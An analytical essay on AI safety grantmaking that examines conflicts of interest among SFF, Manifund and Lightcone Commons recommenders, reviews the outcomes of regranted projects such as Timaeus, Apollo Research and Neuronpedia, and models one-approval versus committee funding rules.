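Committees were biased toward applicants related to their permanent members. Each additional related member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as an improvement in quality of a quarter of a standard deviation. But committees also judged quality better when they knew the area. The link between quality and funding was over 50% stronger for applicants related to at least one permanent member. Treating these applicants like any others would have made the funded research 2% to 3% worse, measured by citations and publications. In the published version,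 *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

Li's paper also includes a simple model of when to stop listening to a biased expert. Suppose the best alternative use of the money is worth *U*, and the reviewer gets a private benefit *B* when a related project wins. The reviewer will recommend any related project that seems worth more than *U* − *B*. If *U* is 10 and *B* is 2, projects worth between 8 and 10 get money they shouldn't. The committee should follow the advice while the reviewer's knowledge is worth more than the mistakes, and ignore it once *B* gets too large. An SFF donor can ignore biased advice, but a Manifund donor can't, at least for the current budget, because the regrantor makes the decision.

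Bias could easily do more harm in AI safety than at the NIH. An NIH score is the average of several dozen votes, so one biased reviewer can't change it much, but a regrantor decides alone. Citing someone's papers is also a much weaker tie than employing or supervising them. But new projects have less of a public record than NIH applicants, so personal knowledge may be more useful.

Closeness may not always make reviewers more generous. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (2016) cites a blinded experiment in which reviewers scored applications more harshly when the subject was closer to their own. An average gain can also hide harm to outsiders. Li warned in the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) that people without connections may decide not to enter a field that looks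 clubby.

### A recommender's own organisation

Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, the chief executive and president of the AI safety organisation Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), were two of the six Main Track recommenders in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) 2025 round. MIRI received a recommendation of $1,607,000 in that round. SFF lists $1,561,000 of this (97%) under the Freedom Track, on which neither of them served, and $46,000 under the Main Track. Most of the total was a matching pledge, so MIRI had to raise $1,392,000 from other donors to collect all of it.

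A rule that made recommenders with conflicts step aside would produce roughly this result. SFF's 2025 announcement doesn't include a conflict rule or list the recommenders' employers, but Mowshowitz described the rule that applied when he served in 2021. Recommenders declared their conflicts, and the panel voted on them at its first meeting. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but couldn't fund it or otherwise take part in the discussion. Mowshowitz thought this hurt applicants less than one might expect, since they needed only one other recommender to be enthusiastic. MIRI evidently had at least one enthusiastic recommender on the Freedom Track.

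The Main Track's $46,000 could have come from any of its other four members, though figures for whole tracks don't show whether it did. The round also included $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, of which the Main Track supplied $251,000. MIRI was to receive half of the full grant on the programme's behalf. Handling money for another project is a weaker interest than receiving it for one's own, and SFF's announcement doesn't show whether the panel treated it as a conflict.

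In theory, stepping aside still leaves a gap. In the S-process, it doesn't matter who pays for a project, so a recommender who can't fund their own organisation could pay for other projects that a sympathetic colleague likes, leaving the colleague more to spend on the organisation. SFF's figures show no sign that anyone has done this, but it would look exactly like two people honestly agreeing about a project.

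### A regrantor's own research and students

In January 2024 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, granted $190,000 from Manifund's regranting money to a project on removing dangerous knowledge from AI models. Berkeley students Alexander Pan and Nathaniel Li led the research. The grant was to pay consultants and contractors to help build a set of test questions about weapons and cyberattacks. Hendrycks wrote "I will be helping advise this project" under the conflicts of interest heading in Manifund's *Removing Hazardous Knowledge from AIs*.

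The results appeared that summer in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which released 3,668 multiple-choice questions and a method for making a model forget the answers. Of the paper's 46 authors, the two students come first and Hendrycks comes last, the position that usually goes to the senior researcher. He had therefore used donors' money to support a paper that he went on to co-author. The disclosure covered his role as an adviser, and advisers in this field often become authors, so a reader could have guessed that he would too. The stated budget was for contractors, so his gain was in research and reputation.

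Rachel Weinberg approved the grant for Manifund. In her comment, she said the research was clearly within Manifund's scope but didn't mention the conflict. She cut the amount from $280,000 because only $190,000 was left in the regrantors' pot. Hendrycks had reviewed the project's budget himself.

Neel Nanda's case is smaller, and he disclosed more. In May 2026 he gave $19,200 through Manifund to two researchers he was supervising at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors. They were studying subliminal learning, in which one AI model picks up a trait, such as a fondness for owls, from another model's apparently unrelated outputs. The grant paid each of them for two months when MATS wasn't, at MATS's usual rates. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), on which Nanda is the last author, traces the effect to a single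 pattern added to the model's internal activity.

In Manifund's *MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning*, Nanda called funding a paper by two researchers he mentored "an obvious conflict of interest". He wasn't too worried, because he made no money from it and his standard for mentoring people was noticeably higher than his standard for funding them. That higher standard is a good argument that the two researchers were capable, but a weaker argument that their paper deserved the money more than a stranger's project, because Nanda would share the credit for their paper but not for the stranger's work.

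Manifund encourages regrantors to fund people they have taught. Evan Hubinger had mentored Jesse Hoogland at MATS, and in 2023 he and three other regrantors gave Hoogland's group, Timaeus, $143,200. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, a Manifund reviewer calls this "the sweet spot for regranting" because Hubinger knew things about Hoogland that other donors didn't. Manifund's staff had earlier written that they were less excited by Hubinger's grant to MATS itself than by his grants to his own MATS students, who had less money and were less well known.

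A ban on funding one's own students would have cost Timaeus more than Hubinger's share of the money, since Weinberg and Ryan Kidd contributed partly because Hubinger had endorsed the project. Kidd had his own connection through MATS, which he helps run.

### Collaborators and competitors

Two of the four regrantors who backed Lightcone Infrastructure in Manifund's 2025 cycle attached conflict-of-interest notes. Lauren Mangla works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop, and disclosed that it had been working with Lightcone on new projects, according to Manifund. Thomas Larsen, who gave $10,000, attached the other note.

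Both regrantors argued that Lightcone struggles to get money from many of the usual funders. That would be a good reason for a regrantor to step in, though SFF had recommended $1,311,000 for Lightcone in its 2025 round, so at least one large funder was willing. Because the regrantors explained their reasons publicly, readers can judge the argument separately from the relationship.

Conflicts of interest between competitors are harder to spot because competitors don't usually work together. Kidd's programme, MATS, trains AI safety researchers, and so does PIBBSS. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Kidd explained why he had nevertheless given it $25,000. He thought MATS had the better overall mix of research, but that PIBBSS supported speculative work which might matter a great deal if AI turned out to be harder to control than he expected. His explanation offers some reassurance, but a regrantor who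 avoided funding a rival would leave no record, because Manifund publishes only the grants that people make.

Kidd was more cautious about a proposed study of how much good AI safety organisations do, because he runs one. He explained on Manifund that he paid for only part of it to leave room for other donors and reduce his conflict of interest. He also listed his other roles, including a board seat and advising several projects.

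SFC's advisory panel raises the same problem for organisations. Three of its four named members (the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation) had received SFF recommendations the year before, so they may well have been commenting on competitors. SFC doesn't publish who abstained.

### Fees, and a platform that raises money too

Recommenders on *Lightcone Commons* earn 2% of the money they direct, which gives them a reason to want more money to pass through their lists. For example, a recommender who persuades donors to keep $1 million for a later round gives up $20,000. The rate is the same for every applicant, so the fee gives no reason to prefer one project to another. Donors also choose which recommenders to follow, so recommenders have a financial incentive to have opinions that donors find convincing.

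Some payment seems fair for at least a week's work. A fixed fee would pay for that time without rewarding volume, but it would pay a careless recommender as much as a careful one unless donors could adjust it afterwards.

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the platform, charges another 3%. At launch, Habryka expected the first round to distribute about $20 million, which would bring in about $600,000 before discounts for large donors. Manifund also has a financial interest in moving more money through its regranting programme, as it asks donors to the programme to contribute 5% towards its running costs.

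Lightcone also combines several roles that other funders keep apart. Habryka is both organiser and recommender, and *Lightcone Commons* says that Lightcone staff read all the applications first and give them star ratings. Lightcone raises money from some of the donors it serves. In SFF's 2025 round, it received $1,311,000 for itself and was the receiving charity for four other grants worth about $1.2 million. A recommender who wants Habryka to keep them on has a reason to think well of Lightcone, even if Habryka never mentions it.

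The launch announcement has no rule on whether recommenders can fund their own organisations, although several of them lead or help run one. The platform shows each recommender's list to all the donors and other recommenders by default, so a donor could easily notice if a recommender had put their own employer at the top. Applicants and the public can't see the lists. The platform also allows pseudonyms, which make it harder for colleagues to notice a conflict. Habryka expects pseudonyms to be rare, because he is less likely to select people who want to hide their identity.

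### Employees and shareholders of AI companies

Nanda works at Google DeepMind and Ethan Perez at Anthropic, according to their Manifund profiles. Together they directed about $560,000 in the 2025 cycle, more than a quarter of the total. They also gave Forethought most of its regrantor funding. Forethought's ideas had influenced Perez's research, so he knew the value of its work firsthand and also stood to benefit from more of it.

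The company employees might favour research their employer can use, or avoid funding work that would embarrass or restrict it. They each gave $10,000 to Transluce for public oversight of AI, so they were willing to fund some outside scrutiny. As with competitors, the grants they never considered would be better evidence, but nobody has a list of those.

Manifund wants more regrantors from AI labs. In its plan for 2026, it noted that many of its best regrantors had been lab employees, who now had money of their own, and asked them to pay for part of their budgets. Spending their own money removes one conflict, because there is no donor whose trust they could abuse. But it could create another if much of their wealth is in company shares. Their giving would then grow when the company does well, and a small organisation that depends on them may hesitate to criticise their employer. Naming the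 employer on each grant would warn readers about this conflict, but the organisation would still depend on the money.

The largest donors have had similar financial interests. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first major investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Even a completely impartial recommender at SFF is therefore advising people who have had a stake in an AI company. These stakes clearly haven't stopped SFF from funding the industry's opponents, since its 2026 round included almost $1.5 million for PauseAI, but a subtler preference in what gets funded would be much harder to see.

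Coefficient Giving adopted a policy in October 2026 of donating equity in AI companies. Donating shares ends the owner's chance of private profit, but the receiving charity's future budget depends on the company's success until the charity sells them.

### Trying the remedies on these cases

| Programme | When a judge must step aside | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| SFF | In 2021, after the panel voted that there was a conflict; no rule in the 2025 announcement | Money from each track, but not from each person |
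| Manifund | Apparently no published rule | The regrantor, amount, reasons and any declared conflict |
| LTFF, now closed | The other fund managers decided | Reports on its grants |
| Lightcone Commons | No rule in the launch announcement | No grants published by 1 November 2026 |

The LTFF's managers recorded possible conflicts in a shared spreadsheet. They could report their own or a colleague's, and the others decided what to do. The fund later asked the public to comment on a written policy. *Request for feedback draft of a COI policy for the long term* proposed it as a supplement to the Centre for Effective Altruism's general policy, which covered a narrower range of conflicts, such as direct financial interests. The general policy would probably miss most of the cases above, which involved supervision, shared work or friendship. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published a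 summary of its own policy, with a section on conflicts in investigating and recommending grants.

Recusal works best when someone else can take over. It would have done MIRI little harm, if the 2021 rule still applied, because nine or ten other recommenders could fund it. On Manifund, the project would often have to find a new backer. Nanda's students could have asked Kidd, but he runs the programme they belonged to. A strict recusal rule would also have stopped Hubinger from acting on what he knew about Hoogland, and Manifund gave him a budget so that he could use that kind of knowledge.

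Public disclosure suits these cases better, and Manifund's regrantors seem to take it seriously. But it only helps if someone reads the disclosure and can act on it. Donors can refuse to top up a regrantor's budget later, but by then the first grant has gone out. Hendrycks's disclosure doesn't seem to have led to any further questions before Manifund approved the grant.

That grant did have a second approver. But Weinberg's stated reason was about scope, and a project can pass all of Manifund's usual checks, including the one on its charitable mission, even when the regrantor is one of its authors. Manifund's approvers also sometimes fund the projects they approve. Austin Chen, for example, approved the AI Digest project and gave it $10,000 in the same comment. Asking an unconnected regrantor to pay a small part of the cost would be a more useful check, but that person would have to judge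 the work independently. At Timaeus, some of the extra donors were partly relying on Hubinger.

Rotation addresses a different problem, that the same judge might favour the same friends year after year. In 2021 Tallinn chose SFF's panel partly at random and mixed new members with returning ones. This makes it harder for anyone to count on a particular judge, but it wouldn't have affected one-off grants like those from Hendrycks and Nanda. Rotation would have helped with MIRI only if SFF had kept MIRI's leaders off the panel in years when MIRI applied. That rule would exclude many suitable recommenders, because they run organisations that need money.

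Publishing each recommender's contribution would show who supplied the Main Track's $46,000 for MIRI and its $251,000 for the Eisenstat programme. But three of the twelve recommenders in 2025 chose to stay anonymous and might not have served if SFF had named them. Others might become less frank if rejected applicants could see who had passed them over. SFF could instead state, for each grant, how many recommenders had declared a conflict and confirm that none of the money came from those recommenders' shares.

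## What became of the projects that regrantors funded?

Evan Hubinger's 2023 grant to his former student Jesse Hoogland is now Manifund's main argument for regranting. In a 2026 appeal for donations, Manifund lists six successes and argues that one of them, Hoogland's research group Timaeus, has made all of Manifund's regranting so far worthwhile.

Manifund chose the six itself. It asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank its regrants in hindsight, then listed those ranked first to fifth and eighth. It didn't explain why it left out the sixth and seventh. The six are Long's consciousness research, the WMDP test questions, Timaeus, the newsletter ChinaTalk, the testing organisation Apollo Research, and a pair of linked grants to Neuronpedia and the researcher Joseph Bloom.

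| Project | From regrantors | Other early money | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,000, August 2023 | None yet; SFF gave $455,000 that autumn | Merged into Resolution, which has a $160M grant |
| Neuronpedia | $2,500, July 2023 | $25,000 at about the same time | Research platform used by DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Joseph Bloom | $25,000, July 2023 | $25,000 from a private donor | Widely used software; a senior job at the UK AI Security Institute |
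| ChinaTalk | $38,000, September 2023 to August 2024 | No outside grants | Five full-time staff |
| Apollo Research | $335,000, August to December 2023 | About $2M from Open Philanthropy and SFF | About 40 staff |

If Neuronpedia and Bloom are counted separately, the list covers seven of the 201 projects regrantors have backed and about $741,000 of the $5.1 million they have spent. All seven got their first regrant between July 2023 and January 2024. A list like this can show that regrantors found some excellent projects early, but not how often they did.

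### Grantees who changed their plans

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, first built Neuronpedia as a game in which players worked out what individual neurons in an AI model respond to. Austin Chen gave him $2,500 for work Lin had already done. Chen admired the website and guessed that the programming alone would have cost $10,000 to $20,000, but he had little idea whether it would help AI safety. Another Manifund user told Lin he didn't see how it was useful.

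Lin dropped the game within months and turned the site into a research tool for sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into concepts that people can often recognise. In Neuronpedia's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, he wrote that his earlier funding had run out on 9 February 2024. He was paying the bills himself and working more than 70 hours a week. The LTFF then funded the project, and Manifund lists SFF and AISTOF among its later donors.

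Lin thanked Manifund's team for being his first donors, which confirms that part of the story. But another funder approved $25,000 for Neuronpedia at about the same time, ten times Chen's $2,500. Chen's grant probably encouraged Lin and brought him some attention, but it can't have paid for much of what followed.

Bloom had been working independently for six months when the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch gave him $25,000. A private donor, Dylan Mavrides, gave the same amount. Bloom planned to study small AI models that act in simple grid-like worlds. After four months, he wrote in a progress report on Manifund that he couldn't claim to have "moved the needle" on alignment. He asked both donors whether he could switch to sparse autoencoders, and they agreed. By then he also had six more months of funding from Lightspeed Grants.

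Manifund credits the regrant with the release of SAELens, a software library for this kind of research, and with Bloom's contribution to Gemma Scope, a DeepMind project. Bloom now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems.

Chen and Abramovitch evidently picked capable people, and Abramovitch was willing to let Bloom abandon a plan that wasn't working. That flexibility is an advantage over funders that hold grantees to their original proposals. But neither original project succeeded, so these grants are better evidence that regrantors can judge people than that they can judge research ideas. Bloom was also already known in the field. He maintained TransformerLens, one of its leading software packages, and Neel Nanda had recommended him highly.

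### ChinaTalk and Apollo

ChinaTalk covers China, technology and relations with the United States. Jordan Schneider and Caithrin Rintoul were running it part-time on $35,000 a year when Joel Becker and Hubinger began funding it. *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* confirms that Becker's share was $17,550. Becker thought philanthropists were avoiding the subject because they lacked expertise or feared the politics.

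ChinaTalk's newsletter grew from 26,000 to 51,000 subscribers after its first regrant, according to *What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson, 2025), a review of Manifund's grants by a member of its staff. Richardson was especially impressed that ChinaTalk had covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before most Western observers noticed it. ChinaTalk has since raised money from Emergent Ventures, Macroscopic and Coefficient Giving.

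Schneider's newsletter might have grown quickly anyway, since Western interest in Chinese AI rose sharply over the same period. But the grant let him cut back on paid consulting when no other outside funder had offered support. The case for regranting is stronger here than at Apollo, where other funders had already paid for most of the launch.

Apollo tests AI models for scheming, which means secretly pursuing their own aims. It started in May 2023 with eight people. Hubinger, Abramovitch and Tristan Hume then agreed to give it a combined $310,000, which was Manifund's largest grant at the time, according to Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*. The total later reached $335,000. Apollo has since tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release.

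Manifund admits that this success is less exciting than some others because Apollo already had about $2 million. The regrantors supplied roughly a seventh of its early money. Manifund still estimates a tenfold return, assuming that Apollo's new public benefit corporation raised about $20 million from investors in 2026. Those investors presumably hope to make a profit, so the amount they paid is a poor measure of how much Apollo has done for safety.

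### The first money for Timaeus

Hoogland and three colleagues asked Manifund to fund a six-month test of developmental interpretability. They suspected that AI models acquire new internal structure through abrupt changes during training, known as phase transitions, and that finding these changes would help researchers understand the finished model. Their application listed no other funding, though they had also applied to Lightspeed and SFF. When Timaeus announced its launch that October, it reported a Manifund grant of $142,000 and named Hubinger as one of its two advisers.

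The research supported part of the idea. In a second application from 2024, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus reported that it could detect phase transitions in very small models, and that larger models also developed in stages but without such sharp transitions. Timaeus had set out to learn whether its approach was viable, and concluded that it was.

That was the group's own assessment. Adam Gleave, who funded it in 2024, was impressed by how well the team worked. But he hadn't examined the research in depth, and he was wary of this type of theory because similar ones had explained less than people hoped. He also disclosed that he advised Timaeus informally and that Hoogland rented space from his organisation.

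Larger funders later supported Timaeus. SFF gave it about $455,000 in late 2023, and Coefficient Giving made two grants in 2025 that Manifund puts at $2 million and $1.5 million. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists one of these at $1,557,000. In June 2026 Timaeus merged with researchers from AISI to form Resolution, a non-profit that plans to use AI to speed up theoretical and experimental work on alignment. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported Coefficient's grant to Resolution in July.

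The regrantors' funding most likely let Timaeus start earlier. SFF already had an application from the group, and Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have received its later funding regardless. Hoogland told Manifund he was "pretty sure" that public backing from named people also helped him win over SFF and other funders. He is in a good position to know, but he was also thanking his first donors and may have overstated their role.

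### How $143,000 became $7.6 million

Manifund estimates what those first donors would have earned if Timaeus had been a start-up and they had bought shares. It credits Timaeus with $32 million, or 20% of Resolution's $160 million. That is about 53 times the $599,700 that Timaeus raised from all donors in 2023. At that return, the regrantors' $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund says it has spent on regranting since 2023.

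No money came back to Manifund, so the regrant "repaid" the programme only in imaginary shares. Even counting those shares, the result depends heavily on the inputs.

According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, only $108 million of the grant is unconditional. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. If the calculation counts only the $108 million, the regrant is worth about $5.15 million, slightly less than the programme's cost.

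The share credited to Timaeus makes a bigger difference. Manifund considers 20% conservative because roughly half of the founding team came from Timaeus. Four of the seven founders Resolution named had worked at Timaeus, and three of those four were on the team that applied to Manifund in 2023. By headcount alone, 20% does look low.

Coefficient Giving seems to associate Resolution more with Geoffrey Irving than with Timaeus. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) calls Resolution "a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving" and doesn't mention Timaeus. Irving was chief scientist at AISI and had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. If Coefficient funded Resolution mainly because of him, Timaeus might deserve 5% of the credit, and the regrant would be worth $1.9 million.

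| Grant money counted | Credit to Timaeus | Return | Value of the regrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $160M | 50% | 133 times | $19.1M |
| $160M | 20% | 53 times | $7.6M |
| $108M | 20% | 36 times | $5.15M |
| $160M | 10% | 27 times | $3.8M |
| $160M | 5% | 13 times | $1.9M |
| $108M | 5% | 9 times | $1.3M |

Timaeus would need to deserve about 14% of the credit for the whole grant, or just over 20% for the unconditional part, to cover the programme's cost. Reasonable people could estimate its share as above or below those thresholds.

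Manifund states two further assumptions. The first is that everyone who gave in the same year paid the same price, which is probably unfair to the regrantors, since the first investors in a company usually get the cheapest shares. The second is that Timaeus sold the same fraction of itself each year, which lets Manifund use growth in fundraising as a stand-in for growth in value.

Manifund's calculation leaves out dilution, which a venture capitalist would include. If Timaeus had kept selling shares, its first investors would have owned a shrinking part of it. For example, if new investors had bought 20% in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the 2023 investors would have been left with 51% of their original stake, and the $7.6 million would fall to about $3.9 million.

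Funders also had more to spend by 2026. Coefficient's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to an expected $1 billion or more in 2026, about a sixfold increase. A team no better than before could therefore raise much more. Dividing the 53 by six gives a return of about nine times, which is still very good but much less startling. The adjustment is rough because it starts in 2024 and uses only one funder's budget.

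### What a later grant can and can't show

Changing the inputs doesn't fix a more basic problem, which is that the calculation treats the $160 million Coefficient has agreed to spend as a benefit of Resolution's research, when it is a cost. The return would still be 53 times if all of Resolution's research bets failed, which its founders say could happen.

Coefficient's later grant suggests that Hubinger was right about Hoogland's team, because Coefficient's staff know the field well, turn down many good proposals and had good reason to think hard about their largest AI safety grant. It's much weaker evidence that Hubinger's grant changed what the team went on to do.

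The regrantor Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the research organisation Epoch AI $200,000 to try out a new test of AI models. In 2025, Richardson listed the grant among three that suited regranting poorly. Epoch already had substantial funding, the details were confidential, and Richardson worried that the test might help companies build more powerful AI. In 2026, Coefficient renewed its support for Epoch with $68 million over three years. Judged by follow-on funding, Aschenbrenner's grant looks very successful, but Coefficient had been supporting Epoch for years and very probably would have continued without it.

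The measure can also miss good work. Manifund counts the WMDP questions as a success because researchers use them, regardless of how much money the project raised afterwards. Someone who writes a useful report and then moves on will show no return on this measure.

Manifund's better argument is that its regrantors helped Timaeus start months sooner. It cites *AI 2040*, a forecast in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research. If safety researchers have that little time, starting a project three months sooner could matter a great deal.

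Saving months in 2023 may not have sped up events in 2026, though. Resolution's founders attribute their timing to recent progress in AI. Coding agents improved rapidly from late 2025, and AI models had begun producing new mathematics. Neither development depended on when Timaeus opened. If Hoogland had waited for SFF's money, he might have joined Irving in the same month, having done somewhat less research.

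### The grants outside the list

Manifund made grants to 54 projects in 2023, almost entirely with regrantors' money. In its later reviews, it describes some result for six of them (11%): Timaeus, Neuronpedia, Bloom, ChinaTalk, Apollo and Long. It doesn't report there how many of the other 48 finished, changed their plans or stopped giving updates.

The year's largest grant was one of the 48. Aschenbrenner gave $400,000 for computing and other costs of alignment research by junior researchers under Ethan Perez. He paid half at first and the rest two months later, after seeing their progress. The grant made up a fifth of the year's grant money, but it isn't among Manifund's six successes.

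At a review in September 2023, the anonymous donor who provided most of Manifund's first regranting budget thought the grants as a whole were somewhat better than expected. The programme was only a few months old, so the donor was judging the choice of projects and could have seen few results.

Manifund rated its regranting that year 7 out of 10 for the five regrantors with large budgets and 8 out of 10 for those with about $50,000. The regrantors with large budgets were mostly too busy to look for projects. Several spent much of their money in the last weeks of December, and Manifund doubted that the best opportunities had all happened to appear then. Manifund ran out of money and had to reject two recommendations that it would normally have approved.

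Those two projects would make an unusually fair comparison with the funded ones, since a regrantor had picked them and they were rejected only because of timing, but Manifund didn't name them.

Becker's eight grants from 2023 are a small sample, but he published all of them, including the ones that came to little. Besides ChinaTalk and Long, he funded:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
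| Greg Sadler | $10,000 | Running costs of an Australian policy organisation |
| Nuño Sempere | $8,000 | Starting a project called ALERT |
| Holly Elmore | $2,500 | Campaigning for a moratorium on the most advanced AI |
| Marcel van Diemen | $2,500 | A website called The Base Rate Times |
| Zhonghao He | $1,750 | Connecting neuroscience with AI interpretability |
| Alexa Pan | $1,500 | An explainer on China's internet emergency centre |

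Van Diemen hadn't claimed his money when Becker wrote. Sadler and Sempere both later received ACX Grants from Scott Alexander. Sempere's $50,000 went to Sentinel, a team of forecasters that watches for pandemics, wars and other disasters. Counting ChinaTalk and Long, at least four of the eight later raised money elsewhere.

Becker can't take credit for all of that money. In 2021, two years before Becker gave anything, Alexander began funding the policy work that became Sadler's organisation. Pan and He, by contrast, could have done what Becker paid for without another grant.

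Some grantees kept going without secure funding. In 2023 Esben Kran raised $10,000 through Manifund for AI safety hackathons, half of it from the regrantor Renan Araujo. His organisation, Apart Research, received $59,000 from ACX Grants in early 2024. By June 2025 it was appealing for urgent help because its money was about to run out, and regrantors gave it another $115,000.

Even Timaeus had a less successful grant. In its 2024 application, it asked for $670,000 for four projects on practical safety problems. It received $80,680 through Manifund, from Gleave, Chen and others. Hoogland posted the final report in August 2026, more than a year after the work had ended:

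| Proposed project | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests based on understanding a model's internals | The main study went unpublished; some ideas reached a later paper that AISI funded |
| Detecting hidden triggers for bad behaviour | Timaeus built no detector; other researchers succeeded with a related method |
| Why training may teach models to hide bad behaviour | A position paper, and research that continues |
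| How long prompts can defeat safety training | Not done; Timaeus studied related questions elsewhere |

Hoogland blamed the shortage of money and the usual changes of direction in research. The funding was an eighth of the requested budget, too little for anyone to have expected all four projects. The report is more informative than most success stories because it reviews each of the original promises.

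Gavin Leech's 2024 survey of AI safety research also had a middling result. Leech published it that December, but it received about half as many upvotes on LessWrong as the previous edition. Nobody made the polished version planned for policymakers, and the spare money went towards the next edition. Richardson would still have endorsed the grant. Neel Nanda, who had helped pay for it, was less sure that it was a particularly good one.

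Richardson's two other examples of a poor fit were $250,000 from Dan Hendrycks to a publication that his organisation was starting, and $100,000 from Gleave to SaferAI, a French group whose leaders seemed inexperienced for how fast it was growing. Chen thought that donors or foundations could have funded such projects just as well without regrantors, but added that Manifund wasn't calling these bad grants. Hendrycks objected that his publication, *AI Frontiers*, was only a couple of weeks old, too young to judge. Gleave stood by SaferAI and pointed out that it couldn't take money from Open Philanthropy.

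### Results from other programmes

The FTX Future Fund reviewed its own regranting a year before Manifund started. It tried several ways of giving in 2022 and considered regranting the most promising. Manifund reports that the fund thought regranting was especially good at finding new people and projects. Unlike most reviews, the fund's review compared regranting with its other methods. But the fund reached this view within months, when it knew which projects regrantors had found but not what most of those projects would achieve.

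The collapse that November makes later results hard to interpret, because a project that closed in 2023 may have been a bad idea or may just have lost its funder. Manifund's founders recall that the collapse also severely disrupted other funding and left applicants waiting unusually long for decisions.

They have a personal reason to think well of the fund's regrantors, because an offer from one regrantor began the first investment round at Manifold, the prediction-market company from which Manifund grew. Manifund also credits ACX Grants with getting Manifold started. Both programmes may well have been essential, but adding up their successes would count the same company twice.

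The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) published accounts of selected grantees, including Logan Smith, who received $40,000 every six months for about two years. Smith's team, whose lead author was also funded by the LTFF, used sparse autoencoders to find understandable concepts inside language models. Anthropic later published similar research that attracted far more attention. Bloom and Lin, two of Manifund's successes, turned to the same technique soon afterwards. The LTFF, a slower and more committee-like fund, had already been supporting this line of research.

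Alexander reports on earlier grantees when he announces new rounds of ACX Grants. He chooses the winners himself with advice from evaluators, so his programme resembles regranting. He announced 33 grants on Astral Codex Ten in early 2024, and at least three of the recipients received another in 2025.

Elaine Perlman, who campaigns for tax credits for kidney donors, received grants of $50,000 and then $94,000. By the second grant, 29 members of Congress had co-sponsored her bill, though *ACX Grants Results 2025* cites prediction markets that gave it a 25% chance of passing that year. Sadler received $65,000 both times, and Alexander now calls Sadler's organisation one of the most influential in Australian AI safety. Kurtis Lockhart, who works on African cities, received $100,000 and then $85,000.

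Alexander's second grant is a different kind of evidence from Coefficient's support for Timaeus. He had seen what the first grant achieved, but he was also partly judging his own decision to make it.

| Programme | Projects followed | Who judged success | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund, 2026 | Seven of 201 | Manifund, with Claude's ranking | None |
| Manifund, September 2023 | Grants in the first few months | The main donor | The donor's expectations |
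| FTX Future Fund, 2022 | Its regrants to date | The fund | Its other ways of giving |
| LTFF | Selected grantees | The fund | None |
| ACX Grants | Grantees mentioned in later rounds | Alexander | None |

None of these programmes compared its grantees with similar applicants it had turned down. Alexander came close to making that comparison possible in 2024, when he planned to have Manifund list the rejected ACX projects on an impact market. Investors could back a project there, and later funders could reward those investors if the project did well. Each listing would leave a public record of a project he had passed over, to compare with the 33 he chose.

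## When should one person's yes be enough?

Manifund's successes show that some regrantors chose well, but we don't know whether a committee would have chosen worse, because nobody has given the same AI safety applications to both. Economists have worked out when each arrangement should do better in theory, and the answer depends largely on how bad a mistake would be and how differently the judges think.

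### The arithmetic of a single yes

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of organising people who sometimes misjudge projects. A hierarchy funds a project only if every level approves it, while a polyarchy funds it if any one person does, so a polyarchy misses fewer good projects but funds more bad ones. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds committees that can require any number of approvals. If each of *n* judges independently approves a certain kind of project with probability *p*, the chance of at least *k* approvals is the sum of C(*n*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*) for every *j* from *k* to *n*.

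Suppose a funder receives 200 applications, of which 20 are good. Five judges read them all and decide independently, each approving a good application 30% of the time and a bad one 5% of the time. The chance that all five reject a good application is 0.7^5, or about 17%. If one yes is enough, the other 83% are funded, which is 16.6 good projects on average. By the same calculation, the funder also supports an average of 40.7 of the 180 bad applications.

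| Approvals needed | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 16.6 | 40.7 | 29% |
| Two of five | 9.4 | 4.1 | 70% |
| Three of five | 3.3 | 0.2 | 94% |
| Any number, if all five judges have the same taste | 6 | 9 | 40% |

Compared with a majority vote, the one-yes rule funds 13.4 more good projects and 40.5 more bad ones. It therefore does better if the gain from a good project is more than about three times the loss from a bad one, counting the grant money in both cases.

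Requiring two approvals is often better than requiring one or three. Lowering the requirement from two to one adds 7.2 good projects and 36.7 bad ones, which is worthwhile only if the benefit of a good project is more than about five times the harm of a bad one. Raising it from two to three makes sense only if the benefit is less than about 0.6 times the harm. Between those ratios, a judge should have to persuade one colleague but not a majority.

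The one-yes rule also needs a lot more money, because it funds 57 projects while the two-yes rule funds 13 or 14. A donor who could afford only 13 or 14 grants and picked them at random from the 57 would fund about four good projects, compared with nine under the two-yes rule.

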